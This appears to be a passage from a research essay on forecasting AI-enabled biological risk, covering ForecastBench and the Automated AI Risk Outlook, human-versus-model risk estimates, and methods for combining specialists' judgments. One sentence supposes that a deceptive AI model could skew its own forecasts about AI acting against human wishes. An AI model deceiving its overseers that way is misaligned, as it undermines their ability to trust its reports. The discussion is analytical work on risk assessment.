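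People can still interpret the parts of a question differently after it is split. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) asked experts about a single step in a cyberattack: whether criminals could develop and deploy malware with AI's help. Eleven of the twenty invited experts took part, seven answered every question, and some interpreted the questions differently from others. Righetti had the same problem with the larger survey's question about whether a virus design capable of causing an epidemic already exists. The answers fell into two clusters, partly because some people cited past pandemic viruses that would not necessarily cause a pandemic today.

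Some analysts break the risk into parts but don't estimate it numerically. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) rates how likely it is that attempts, success rates and severity will each increase, using terms such as "realistic possibility" from a scale used in British intelligence assessments. This avoids false precision, but the ratings don't show how large an increase would be. A highly likely rise in the success rate could still be tiny, so readers can't tell whether AI adds ten expected deaths a year or ten thousand.

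Researchers could test which design works better on questions that resolve soon. For example, when Active Site repeats its trial, researchers could randomly assign half the forecasters to predict the share of novices who complete all three tasks, and the other half to predict the share who complete each task among those who completed the earlier ones.

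## Forecasts of biological risk made by AI models

Righetti's reviewers each spent about five hours on one set of estimates. AI models can research similar questions in minutes. By mid-2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as superforecasters on questions that resolve soon. The models are generalists in that nobody picked them for their knowledge of epidemics, although several also outscore virologists on written tests. The Forecasting Research Institute now publishes AI models' forecasts of catastrophic risks, including human-caused epidemics.

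### How ForecastBench compares AI with people

ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting skill, has two kinds of question. A program generates the dataset questions by filling in templates with published data, such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. Market questions come from four forecasting sites, including Metaculus and RAND's. One market question asked whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Systems submit their forecasts before the answers are known and appear on the main leaderboard after 50 days.

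The superforecasters took part only once, in 2024, so they answered different questions from today's systems. The institute adjusts all Brier scores for question difficulty, but it acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

The leading AI entrant in July 2026 was a system from the company Cassi AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The system splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability.

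"Parity" means that a statistical test found no significant difference in accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41, so if the two were equally accurate, the system would fall at least this far behind by chance about 41% of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were roughly one standard error behind the superforecasters, with p-values of 0.14 to 0.16, which is weaker evidence of parity. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

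AI models matched superforecasters slightly earlier than the trend had suggested. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. Scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, which pointed to parity in late 2026. On the LEAP panel in early 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters, not just match them, by 2028. The median expert expected this by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. No system had clearly done so by July 2026.

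### Good Judgment's criticisms

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to how the institute had presented those dates. The institute's blog post called superforecasters the most "bullish" group on automated forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many who expected an early AI win also thought it would mean little. These forecasters noted that the human baseline dated from 2024 and that many questions favoured whoever could process the most data. One forecaster added that if enough systems tried, some system would eventually pass by luck.

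That last worry is reasonable. If 20 systems each had an independent 10% chance of outranking the superforecasters by luck, there would be an 88% chance that at least one did. But the complaint about presentation is only partly fair, because the same blog post mentioned that forecasters disputed the milestone's importance, and the superforecasters' median date was in fact the earliest.

After the July result, Good Judgment added in *Not So Fast* that the 2024 superforecasters had worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally work in teams and update often, so the benchmark probably understates what they can do.

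However, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) finds a similar result when comparing bots with people who are still competing. Ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935), compared with about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. An outdated human baseline can't explain that change. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so averaging helps much less when most of the forecasters are poor.

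*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, found that leaked answers or statistical noise could still explain claims that AI models match human forecasters. Leaks mainly affect tests on past events, because a model's search may return a page written after the outcome. They matter less when models forecast events that haven't happened yet, but noise is still a problem.

Good Judgment's most relevant objection for epidemic risk is that models may be copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts on market questions correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, a post on a forecasting forum, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters' median and Cassi's system, had reliably beaten those prices by August 2026. Copying a good price is a sensible way to score well, but a forecaster who relies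 on it would have little basis for forecasting a deliberate epidemic, because there is no comparable price to copy.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of risk forecasts by four leading models. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the dashboard uses the highest scorers on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one scale, but includes only one model from each family. At launch the four were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

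According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation and a list of its main sources. The process runs every week, and the group forecast is the unweighted median of the four models' forecasts.

The table compares the models' forecasts from 10 September with the median answers that LEAP's experts gave to similar questions in May and June. A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least about 10% of the world's population.

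| Event | AI models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

Almost all of the difference between the models' and the experts' forecasts for 2050 concerns AI. Subtracting the median AI forecast from the median total leaves 2.5% for the models and 2.2% for the experts. Medians don't subtract exactly, but the two groups' forecasts for the other dangers seem similar.

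The four models' forecasts for an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The middle two forecasts must therefore average 6%, and since neither can be above 7.5%, neither can be below 4.5%. This puts three of the models between 4.5% and 7.5%, while Opus 5 was below the human experts' median. The three similar forecasts are not independent, because all four models come from two companies and probably learned from much of the same text.

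Because there are so few models, replacing one can also change the median. If a new model that forecast 7.5% replaced Opus 5, the median would rise from 6% to at least 6.75%, even if nothing in the world had changed. Someone using the dashboard to check whether danger is growing would need to look at each model's own forecasts, which the institute publishes separately.

The models also make conditional forecasts. They first predict the highest score on the Epoch index six months ahead, then estimate the risk if AI does better or worse than that. Their median prediction for March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a result at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. Like the conditional forecasts in the earlier survey, this increase can be read causally or evidentially.

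### Three definitions of a large epidemic

AIRO covers human-caused epidemics at several levels of severity, over periods from six months to the end of the century. Its forecasts are not directly comparable with the 0.3% a year from the institute's two human surveys, because the three projects define the event differently.

| Project | What counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Survey by Williams and colleagues | More than 100,000 deaths | The year 2028 |
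| Survey by Parry and colleagues | At least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | The year 2028 |
| AIRO | Cumulative harm above a threshold, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage | Various, up to 2100 |

An engineered virus that killed 20,000 people and cost $300 billion by closing schools, ports and factories would pass AIRO's threshold but neither of the others. If the same outbreak cost $1.2 trillion, it would also pass the threshold set by Parry and colleagues, but still not the one set by Williams and colleagues.

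At Righetti's value of $8.75 million per life, the $1 trillion damage threshold is equivalent to about 114,000 deaths, close to the 100,000 in the survey by Parry and colleagues. AIRO's $220 billion threshold is equivalent to only about 25,000. An equivalent amount of illness would also meet AIRO's threshold, and because it measures cumulative harm, several smaller outbreaks could reach it together.

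The periods differ too. A constant risk of 0.3% a year, starting in September 2026, adds up to

1 − 0.997^4.3 ≈ 1.3%

by the end of 2030. On a chart, 1.3% would look more than four times as alarming as 0.3%, although it describes the same yearly danger. Converting it back to a yearly rate also requires assuming that the risk stays constant, while the models' forecasts for AI catastrophes rise steeply. Those imply about 0.1% a year until 2030 and nearly 0.3% a year over the following two decades.

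Even the two human surveys are hard to compare. Every epidemic that counts for the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey should also count for the second, so anyone answering both consistently would give the second at least as high a probability. Yet both medians were 0.3%. Different people answered the two surveys, and they disagreed so widely that this could easily have hidden the effect of the broader definition.

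The simplest way to compare models with people would be to give the models the exact question from a human survey. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, did this with a question about AI rather than biological risk. He asked 241 models for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, using the wording of a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The models' median was 10% and the researchers' was 5%. But the researchers' mean was 16.2%, compared with 10.2% for the models, so which group seems more worried depends on whether the median or the mean is used.

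### Can models forecast what they can't practise on?

ForecastBench consists mostly of short-run questions, whereas AIRO's questions are about events decades away that may never happen. A system could predict interest rates very well and still badly misjudge the probability of an engineered epidemic. The same is true of superforecasters, whose record also comes from short-run questions. Nobody can score either group's epidemic forecasts soon enough to be useful. Parity on ForecastBench is therefore a reason to take the models about as seriously as superforecasters, but it can't show that either group's estimates of rare risks are right.

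Cassi's system matched the superforecasters using its own method of searching and combining forecasts. AIRO uses different models and a different procedure, so Cassi's results may not carry over to it.

In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) argues that subjective judgment matters less in forecasting than he used to think. People often rely on it because a full analysis would take too long, but a model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, an AI forecaster from Preseen, a company he works with, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He also finds that models sometimes misapply probability, are overconfident or miss connections that other forecasters would make.

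The speed advantage is probably smaller for deliberate epidemics, because there are few past cases to find. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment argues that machines rely on the past when data are sparse and conditions are changing. Human forecasters also lack data, however, and the teams in the 2022 tournament mostly started from a base rate of zero for large biological attacks. A model can at least search thoroughly for failed plots, laboratory accidents and trial results, though its forecast still depends on how much weight it gives them.

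### Are the models repeating human estimates?

The middle 90% of the models in Kauk's study gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. Newer models agreed more closely than older ones. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating their training data, including published surveys, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned polls, experts, researchers or forecasters. The models may therefore agree more because they draw on the same source than because they share an insight.

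AIRO's models can also look up published forecasts while forecasting. If a model finds the 0.3% from the human surveys and stays near it, its forecast would appear to confirm that figure without adding any evidence. The models don't simply copy the closest survey, since three of the four put the risk of an AI catastrophe at more than twice the LEAP experts' 2%. But they could have been influenced by higher estimates elsewhere, such as the 25% chance of extinction given by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

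The source lists that the models submit would show whether they had consulted such estimates. A better test would be to run each model twice, once with published forecasts blocked from its searches. The model could still draw on what it had learned in training, so Kauk suggests also checking whether models trained without published estimates give the same answers.

### Forecasting the effects of similar systems

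A model that forecasts AI risk is partly forecasting what systems like itself will do, which could be an advantage. Kauk cites research in which models could to some degree predict which questions they would answer correctly, and a model that knows its own abilities well might judge better than an outsider how soon AI will be able to do a task. He also found that the typical risk estimate rose from 7% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. This would fit with more capable models knowing their own abilities better, but it could equally come from differences in training.

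Companies also train their models in how to talk about AI, which could bias a forecast in either direction. A company might prefer a reassuring model, or it might train one on the company's own warnings. Using models from several companies would reduce this bias only if the companies trained them to talk about AI differently.

The problem is most serious for forecasts of AI systems acting against human wishes, which AIRO also collects, because a deceptive model's forecast of deception would be worthless. A model's ability to assess itself is less useful for forecasting epidemics. It may correctly predict that it can explain why a cell culture died, but the forecast also depends on whether a beginner would follow the advice correctly and how many people want to start an epidemic.

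A model's high forecast for AI catastrophe also does not necessarily imply a high forecast for biological risk. Kauk asked the models to choose the most likely cause of extinction or lasting loss of human power from four options. They chose loss of control over AI in 88% of answers and almost never chose malicious use, the category that included AI-enabled bioterrorism.

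## Whether generalists can combine specialists' judgments into one estimate

Few people know enough about AI, laboratory work and attackers to estimate the risk of an epidemic alone, so someone has to combine the specialists' judgments. Most studies comparing generalists with specialists have asked each group to answer the whole question, which takes a different skill from combining other people's judgments.

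### What an integrator does

An integrator is a person or method that combines evidence from several kinds of specialist into one probability. The job includes deciding how much to rely on each specialist and noticing when their answers depend on different assumptions.

Averaging experts' guesses doesn't combine what each specialist knows, and neither does asking every expert to estimate every part of a problem. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median gave a laboratory biologist's guess about terrorists the same weight as a guess from someone who studies threats. Righetti's reviewers each estimated all six quantities in his model, so the terrorism researcher also had to estimate how many science graduates could make a virus. Saeri and colleagues let their 272 experts rate only the areas they knew, which left between 34 and 163 people for each area. But the areas were separate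 groups of risks, so nobody had to combine several specialists' answers into one estimate.

Righetti himself came closer to combining specialists' judgments when he built the model from interviews, case records and forecasts. His six expert reviewers gave answers that are hard to reconcile. In the scenario where AI helps with laboratory work and planning, their median for the number of people able to make a known virus rose from 75,000 to 350,000, and their median for the yearly risk of an epidemic tripled, but their median for expected deaths rose by only 40%. Dividing deaths by risk gives about 2.5 million deaths per epidemic today and 1.2 million with AI, although nothing in the scenario makes the virus milder. The experts may have expected less skilled attackers to cause smaller epidemics, or the medians for different questions may have come from different experts. Someone combining the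 judgments ought to notice this discrepancy and could ask the experts about it.

### Why separate answers can't simply be multiplied

The numbers in this example are invented. An AI expert gives a 50% chance that AI reaches some capability next year. A virologist thinks 20% of novices will succeed at a laboratory task if it does and 2% if it doesn't. A novice's overall chance of success is then

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%

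and the chance that AI reaches the capability and a given novice succeeds is

0.5 × 20% = 10%

An integrator who asks each specialist for one number will get 50% and 11%. Multiplying them gives 5.5%, just over half the right answer. The 11% already accounts for the chance that AI falls short, so multiplying it by 50% counts that chance twice.

An integrator can just as easily make the opposite mistake. If the virologist assumes that AI will have the capability and says 20% without stating that assumption, an integrator who treats 20% as the overall success rate will overestimate that rate by nearly a factor of two. Asking the virologist "Are you assuming that AI gets there?" prevents both mistakes.

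The total risk can go wrong in the same way. Suppose 20 people a year would try if AI reached the capability and 10 if it didn't. The expected number of successes is

0.5 × (20 × 20%) + 0.5 × (10 × 2%) = 2.1

But the average number of attempts (15) times the average success rate (11%) is only 1.65. The missing 0.45 is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together:

average of (X × Y) = average of X × average of Y + covariance of X and Y

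Righetti found a large effect of this kind in his own model, which starts from about 2,000 expected deaths a year. If science graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000. If the share of them who would try rises to one in a million, expected deaths stay below 33,000. If both rise, expected deaths go above 100,000, though adding the two separate increases to the starting figure would give at most 41,000. A virologist who considered only the first change and a terrorism researcher who considered only the second would both badly underestimate the danger.

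Most current risk models ignore such connections and treat their quantities as independent. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which is based on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) say this is rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at one step of an attack tends to be good at others. They also point out that a model with five quantities has ten pairs that might be related, and a model with ten quantities has 45.

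Righetti's six quantities make 15 pairs, too many to ask busy specialists about one by one. An integrator could instead describe two or three levels of AI progress and ask every specialist for an estimate at each level. This accounts for connections between the quantities caused by AI progress, but not for others, such as the tendency of people who succeed in a laboratory to also plan better.

### The case for generalists

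Specialists often have little practice at giving probabilities. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), one expert was supposed to estimate how much AI would raise a quantity but gave a figure three times lower than its value without AI. Another gave the same answer whether the AI could solve only easy tasks or hard ones as well. The second expert may have thought the AI's skill made no difference, but the first had probably overlooked the starting value. A superforecaster would probably catch such a slip, but a careful survey organizer would too. That makes it a better argument for checking specialists' answers than for letting somebody else make the final estimate.

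Generalists also tend to start from how often similar events have happened, which is useful only if they know which events are similar. Williams reports that forecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed about the base rates for most of the biological questions, partly because they doubted the statistics. A specialist may have to settle such disagreements, for instance by judging whether modern medicine would have stopped an outbreak from a century ago.

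A third advantage is that generalists have no discipline to defend. A virologist may be reluctant to believe that a chatbot can replace years of training, and a biosecurity researcher's funding depends on other people's concern about biological attacks. Righetti cites two specialists on nuclear terrorism, Bunn and Mueller, who reached very different conclusions with similar models. A generalist who had published neither view might find it easier to compare their assumptions fairly.

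But forecasters have interests too. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, and a forecaster with a reputation for staying calm may be slow to raise an estimate. An outsider who combines specialists' judgments also has less to lose in their field if the estimate is wrong, which can make the outsider more honest or more careless.

The forecasts of the laboratory trial are the most relevant evidence in generalists' favour, since superforecasters predicted the novices' success rates more accurately than virologists did. But the superforecasters were predicting the result of one experiment and didn't have to reconcile reports from people in different fields.

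### The case against them

Generalists can make the same mistakes as specialists. Both groups expected AI to match the best virologists years later than it did. The laboratory trial then surprised most people in both groups, as Righetti writes for METR, because AI helped less than they had expected. Anyone who relied on agreement between the groups would have underestimated AI the first time and overestimated it the second. This is hardly a reason to prefer specialists, since they were wrong too. But whoever combines the judgments should first see current test scores and trial results, and should hear from people who follow AI closely.

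Generalists also can't judge technical claims without help. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought some good forecasters could compete with specialists on certain estimates, but there were doubts that this would hold for new and highly technical subjects. Jackson and colleagues consider it an open question whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much an AI capability helps with a particular step of a cyberattack.

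An integrator can leave such estimates to specialists, but still has to decide what to do when they disagree. One option is to check how much the disagreement affects the final estimate. Biologists disagree about how likely a released virus would be to cause an epidemic. Righetti's central estimate is 20%, with a range of 10% to 40%, so settling the disagreement would change his result by about a factor of two. His estimate of how many people would try is much less certain, so a generalist with limited access to specialists should probably spend more of that time on that number.

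Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, tested whether a cybersecurity expert could spot false technical claims. They gave the expert twelve probabilities to review, having falsified three of them and the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. The test had only one reviewer and three changes, but repeating it with superforecasters would take little effort and would help show whether generalists can spot such claims too.

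Generalists depend on whoever briefs them. Righetti based the 20% figure largely on private conversations with experts and withheld some details because they are sensitive. A forecaster who can't see those details has to trust him. Hearing from specialists with opposing views would help, unless they all rely on the same source.

### Which arrangements have researchers tried?

The table compares ways of dividing the work. "Tested" means that someone has compared the accuracy of forecasts made that way with the accuracy of forecasts made another way.

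| Arrangement | Main example | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Generalists alone | Superforecasters' answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's studies | Yes, on short-run questions and one laboratory trial |
| Specialists alone | Experts' answers in the same studies | Yes, on the same questions |
| Mixed teams | The 2022 tournament | Not against unmixed teams |
| Generalists supply parts, specialists combine them | RAND's estimate of how many people could cause a pandemic | No |
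| Specialists estimate, generalists question them | The method of Murray and colleagues, used so far on cyberattacks | No |
| Specialists supply parts, generalists combine them | No clear example | No |

In the 2022 tournament, generalists and domain experts worked in mixed teams, but neither group persuaded the other. All participants went through the same stages, so there was no comparison group in which generalists and experts stayed separate. Each person also forecast the whole risk, although a team could have asked its virologist to estimate one part and its AI expert another.

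Generalists working without specialists sometimes do a little more than average their forecasts. In Samotsvety (2024), seven members of the Samotsvety forecasting group estimated the chance that various catastrophes would kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade. If one of them had built a good model of a risk, the group used its result. Otherwise, if enough members had answered, the group took the geometric mean of their odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the geometric mean of two odds is the square root of their product. For forecasts of 0.1% and 10%, this gives about 1%, while the ordinary average is about 5%. Choosing the best model requires judgment about evidence, but taking the geometric mean is only another way of averaging forecasts.

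Cassi AI's system, in which one AI model reviews the forecasts of several others, may be the closest tested example of a generalist combining specialists' judgments. But the other models aren't specialists in different subjects, and most questions on ForecastBench, where the system was tested, were about the near future.

### Published proposals

Murray and colleagues at the research organization SaferAI have published the most detailed plan for who should estimate what. They want people who know both AI and the subject area of the risk to estimate every quantity in a model. These experts first answer alone, then discuss their reasons and answer again. Superforecasters join the discussion to question those reasons, but the experts decide the estimates.

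The same experts answer every question, because estimating one quantity often helps them estimate another. Murray and colleagues then simulate the risk many times. They take all the values in each simulation from a single expert, so each simulation describes a future that at least one expert finds plausible. In the earlier invented example, suppose one expert expects 20 attempts and a 20% success rate, while another expects 10 attempts and a 2% success rate. Keeping each expert's answers together gives an average of 2.1 successes, but mixing them at random gives 1.65.

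This avoids a problem that Murray and colleagues describe, in which experts estimate small steps while picturing different ways of carrying out the attack. The combined result may then not correspond to any attack that could happen. But the method doesn't capture every connection. For example, Murray and colleagues don't model the possibility that more people will attempt an attack if success becomes more likely, which was an important part of Righetti's AI scenario.

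The plan would also be difficult to follow for biology. One model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work, and Murray and colleagues expect fewer people to know both biology and AI than to know both cybersecurity and AI. If hardly anyone can answer every question, different specialists will have to answer different parts, and someone will have to make their answers consistent. Superforecasters seem reasonable candidates for that job.

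Jackson and colleagues list specialists, expert forecasters and AI models simulating specialists as possible sources of estimates, each with drawbacks, but don't say who should do what. AI models are quick and cheap, but using them to estimate the danger from similar models is circular, and policymakers may be less willing to trust them. Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several risk models with different structures. Two risk models can give different estimates of the size of the risk but the same answer about which safeguard would reduce it most, which is enough for some decisions.

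Others question whether the result should be a single probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) argues that policymakers needn't ask only for probabilities and recommends additional ways of handling uncertainty. An integrator could partly answer this objection by publishing the separate estimates and a range along with the final figure. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* makes the related point that asking experts only for the total leaves readers unable to see where the risk comes from. Still, a government with a fixed budget has to weigh epidemics against other dangers, and it will use some probability for them even if nobody writes it down.

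### A death at a plague institute

In October 2026 generalist forecasters at Sentinel, a team that watches for emerging global catastrophes, had to combine evidence like this within days. Sentinel had recruited them from Samotsvety. They considered the death on 2 October of a 28-year-old laboratory worker at an anti-plague institute in Irkutsk, Siberia.

According to The Korea Times' *What do we know about plague institute lab worker's death in Russia?* (2026), the worker died of an unknown type of pneumonia. The authorities quarantined about 200 contacts, and tests on them found no relevant pathogens. Officials didn't link the death to plague or to the worker's job.

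Sentinel's forecasters gave a 0.7% chance (range 0.1% to 2.0%) that plague would kill more than 1,000 people worldwide in the next twelve months. *Top Forecasters On The Plague* (Alexander, 2026) quotes their reasons for the low figure: there were no known further cases, the authorities had quickly isolated the contacts, and antibiotics usually contain plague outbreaks. But they also considered that the strain might resist antibiotics or that the worker might have died of something else. Some thought the more important question was whether the institute had been developing biological weapons.

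The forecasters did much of what an integrator should do. They used evidence from medicine, public health and security, gave one probability, and said what could make their reasons fail. They did this within five days of the death, while a panel like the one Murray and colleagues propose could have taken weeks.

However, two of the reasons, the absence of further cases and the quick isolation of contacts, both depend on Russian officials' account, and would be in doubt if the officials were hiding an accident. To use invented figures, suppose there was a 90% chance that the account was broadly right, in which case the risk was 0.3%, and a 10% chance that it was badly wrong, in which case the risk was 4%. The total risk would be about 0.7%, with 60% of it coming from the possibility that the account was wrong. Sentinel's explanation, as Alexander quotes it, doesn't give separate probabilities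 like these, so a specialist on Russia couldn't easily correct one of them.

Others did doubt the official account. Young (2026), in *Russia says lab worker didn’t die of plague*, reported that the World Health Organization and US experts wanted to know what had caused the pneumonia. A biodefence expert told Young that Russia's anti-plague institutes had helped prevent outbreaks but had also supported the Soviet biological weapons programme. On 8 October the regional governor said the worker had had community-acquired pneumonia (Meduza, *Siberian governor announces ‘all-clear’ following death of Russian plague research institute employee*, 2026), and Russia said it had finished health checks on all the contacts (The Moscow Times, *Russia Says Checks Following Siberian Plague Lab Death Are Complete*, 2026). Three days later the World Health Organization still didn't know the cause (RBC-Ukraine,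 *ВООЗ досі не знає, від чого померла лаборантка протичумного інституту в Іркутську*).

The question also doesn't exactly match the worry. Alexander argues that the real danger must be even less likely than the forecast, because 1,000 plague deaths from any source would count. An AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch gave 1% for the same question and, when Alexander asked further, attributed most of that to the regular epidemics in Madagascar. Plague kills about 60 people a year worldwide, and the worst recent year had 79 deaths. But Alexander's argument holds only if the worker had plague, because deaths from any other disease that spread from the institute wouldn't count.

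Another AI forecaster, from Preseen, gave 0.2%. Traders on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of the World Health Organization declaring a plague pandemic in 2026 at 5%. That is hard to reconcile with the other forecasts, since a pandemic would almost certainly kill more than 1,000 people. Alexander dismisses the market price because prediction markets are unreliable for very small probabilities. A year with fewer than 1,000 deaths would be unsurprising under all four forecasts.

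### How independent are the studies?

The Forecasting Research Institute ran most of the comparisons between superforecasters and specialists on biological risk, including the 2022 tournament, the survey on AI capabilities and the forecasts of the laboratory trial. Some of the people involved had several roles. Righetti co-wrote the survey, was a senior author of the trial and built the bioterrorism model. Superforecasters recommended by the institute reviewed the model. Righetti's employer, the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists the survey among its papers. Donoughe, another co-author of the survey, works at SecureBio, which worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to compare o3 with teams of virologists.

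Some of the specialists' evidence overlaps too. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) found that the consultancy Gryphon Scientific had worked on three of the four early tests of whether AI helps people plan biological attacks. Gryphon's owner, Rocco Casagrande, was one of Righetti's six expert reviewers, and Righetti's estimate of a 20% chance that a release would cause an epidemic draws partly on a 2016 Gryphon review.

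The overlap doesn't mean that anyone was biased. Few people work on the subject, and those who designed an experiment are well placed to write clear questions about it. But the studies could share mistakes, for example if they recruit from the same networks or ask for very small probabilities in the same format. An integrator who treats them as independent will be too confident. If n studies are equally reliable and the correlation between any two studies' errors is r, averaging them is only as good as averaging

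n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent studies. With five studies and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.7. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but a comparison run by a different institute, with different forecasters and specialists, would be worth more than another one from the same group.

### How to test integration directly

Researchers could start with problems that have a known answer. They would give superforecasters, virologists and AI experts short reports from imaginary specialists, with numbers like the 50%, 20% and 2% in the invented example, and ask for the combined probability. Some reports would state their assumptions clearly and others would mention them only in passing. The results would quickly show whether superforecasters are better than the other two groups at noticing when two specialists' answers are incompatible.

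A second stage would use real questions that need several kinds of knowledge and resolve within a year. One might be whether a new AI model will reach a given score on a biology test and also raise novices' success rate in a laboratory by a stated amount. Such laboratory trials are rare, so most questions would have to come from other areas, such as vaccine trials, disease outbreaks and cyberattacks. For each question, each specialist would write a short report on their own part and give probabilities under stated conditions.

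The researchers would then give the same reports to equal-sized, randomly chosen groups of superforecasters and specialists. Another group of superforecasters would get no reports. The researchers would also combine the specialists' probabilities with a simple formula, to test whether human judgment improves on it. If the formula did as well as the superforecasters, governments would only need someone to check that the specialists had answered under the same conditions.

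Two further changes would test the main objections to generalists. The researchers could insert a false technical claim into a few reports, as Murray and colleagues did, and count how often each group noticed the false claim and how often it objected to true ones. They could also give half of each group a report from a worried specialist and the other half a report from a sceptic. The gap between the two halves' final estimates would show how much each group's estimates depend on the report it reads.

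The second stage would have to be fairly large. Suppose superforecasters' Brier scores were better than the formula's by 0.02 on average, and the difference typically varied by 0.10 from question to question. For an 80% chance of detecting the advantage at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about

(2.8 × 0.10 / 0.02)² = 196

questions. That is feasible for a forecasting tournament, though getting specialists to write several reports for each question would be expensive. The questions would also be about fairly common events, so the result might not carry over to very rare ones.
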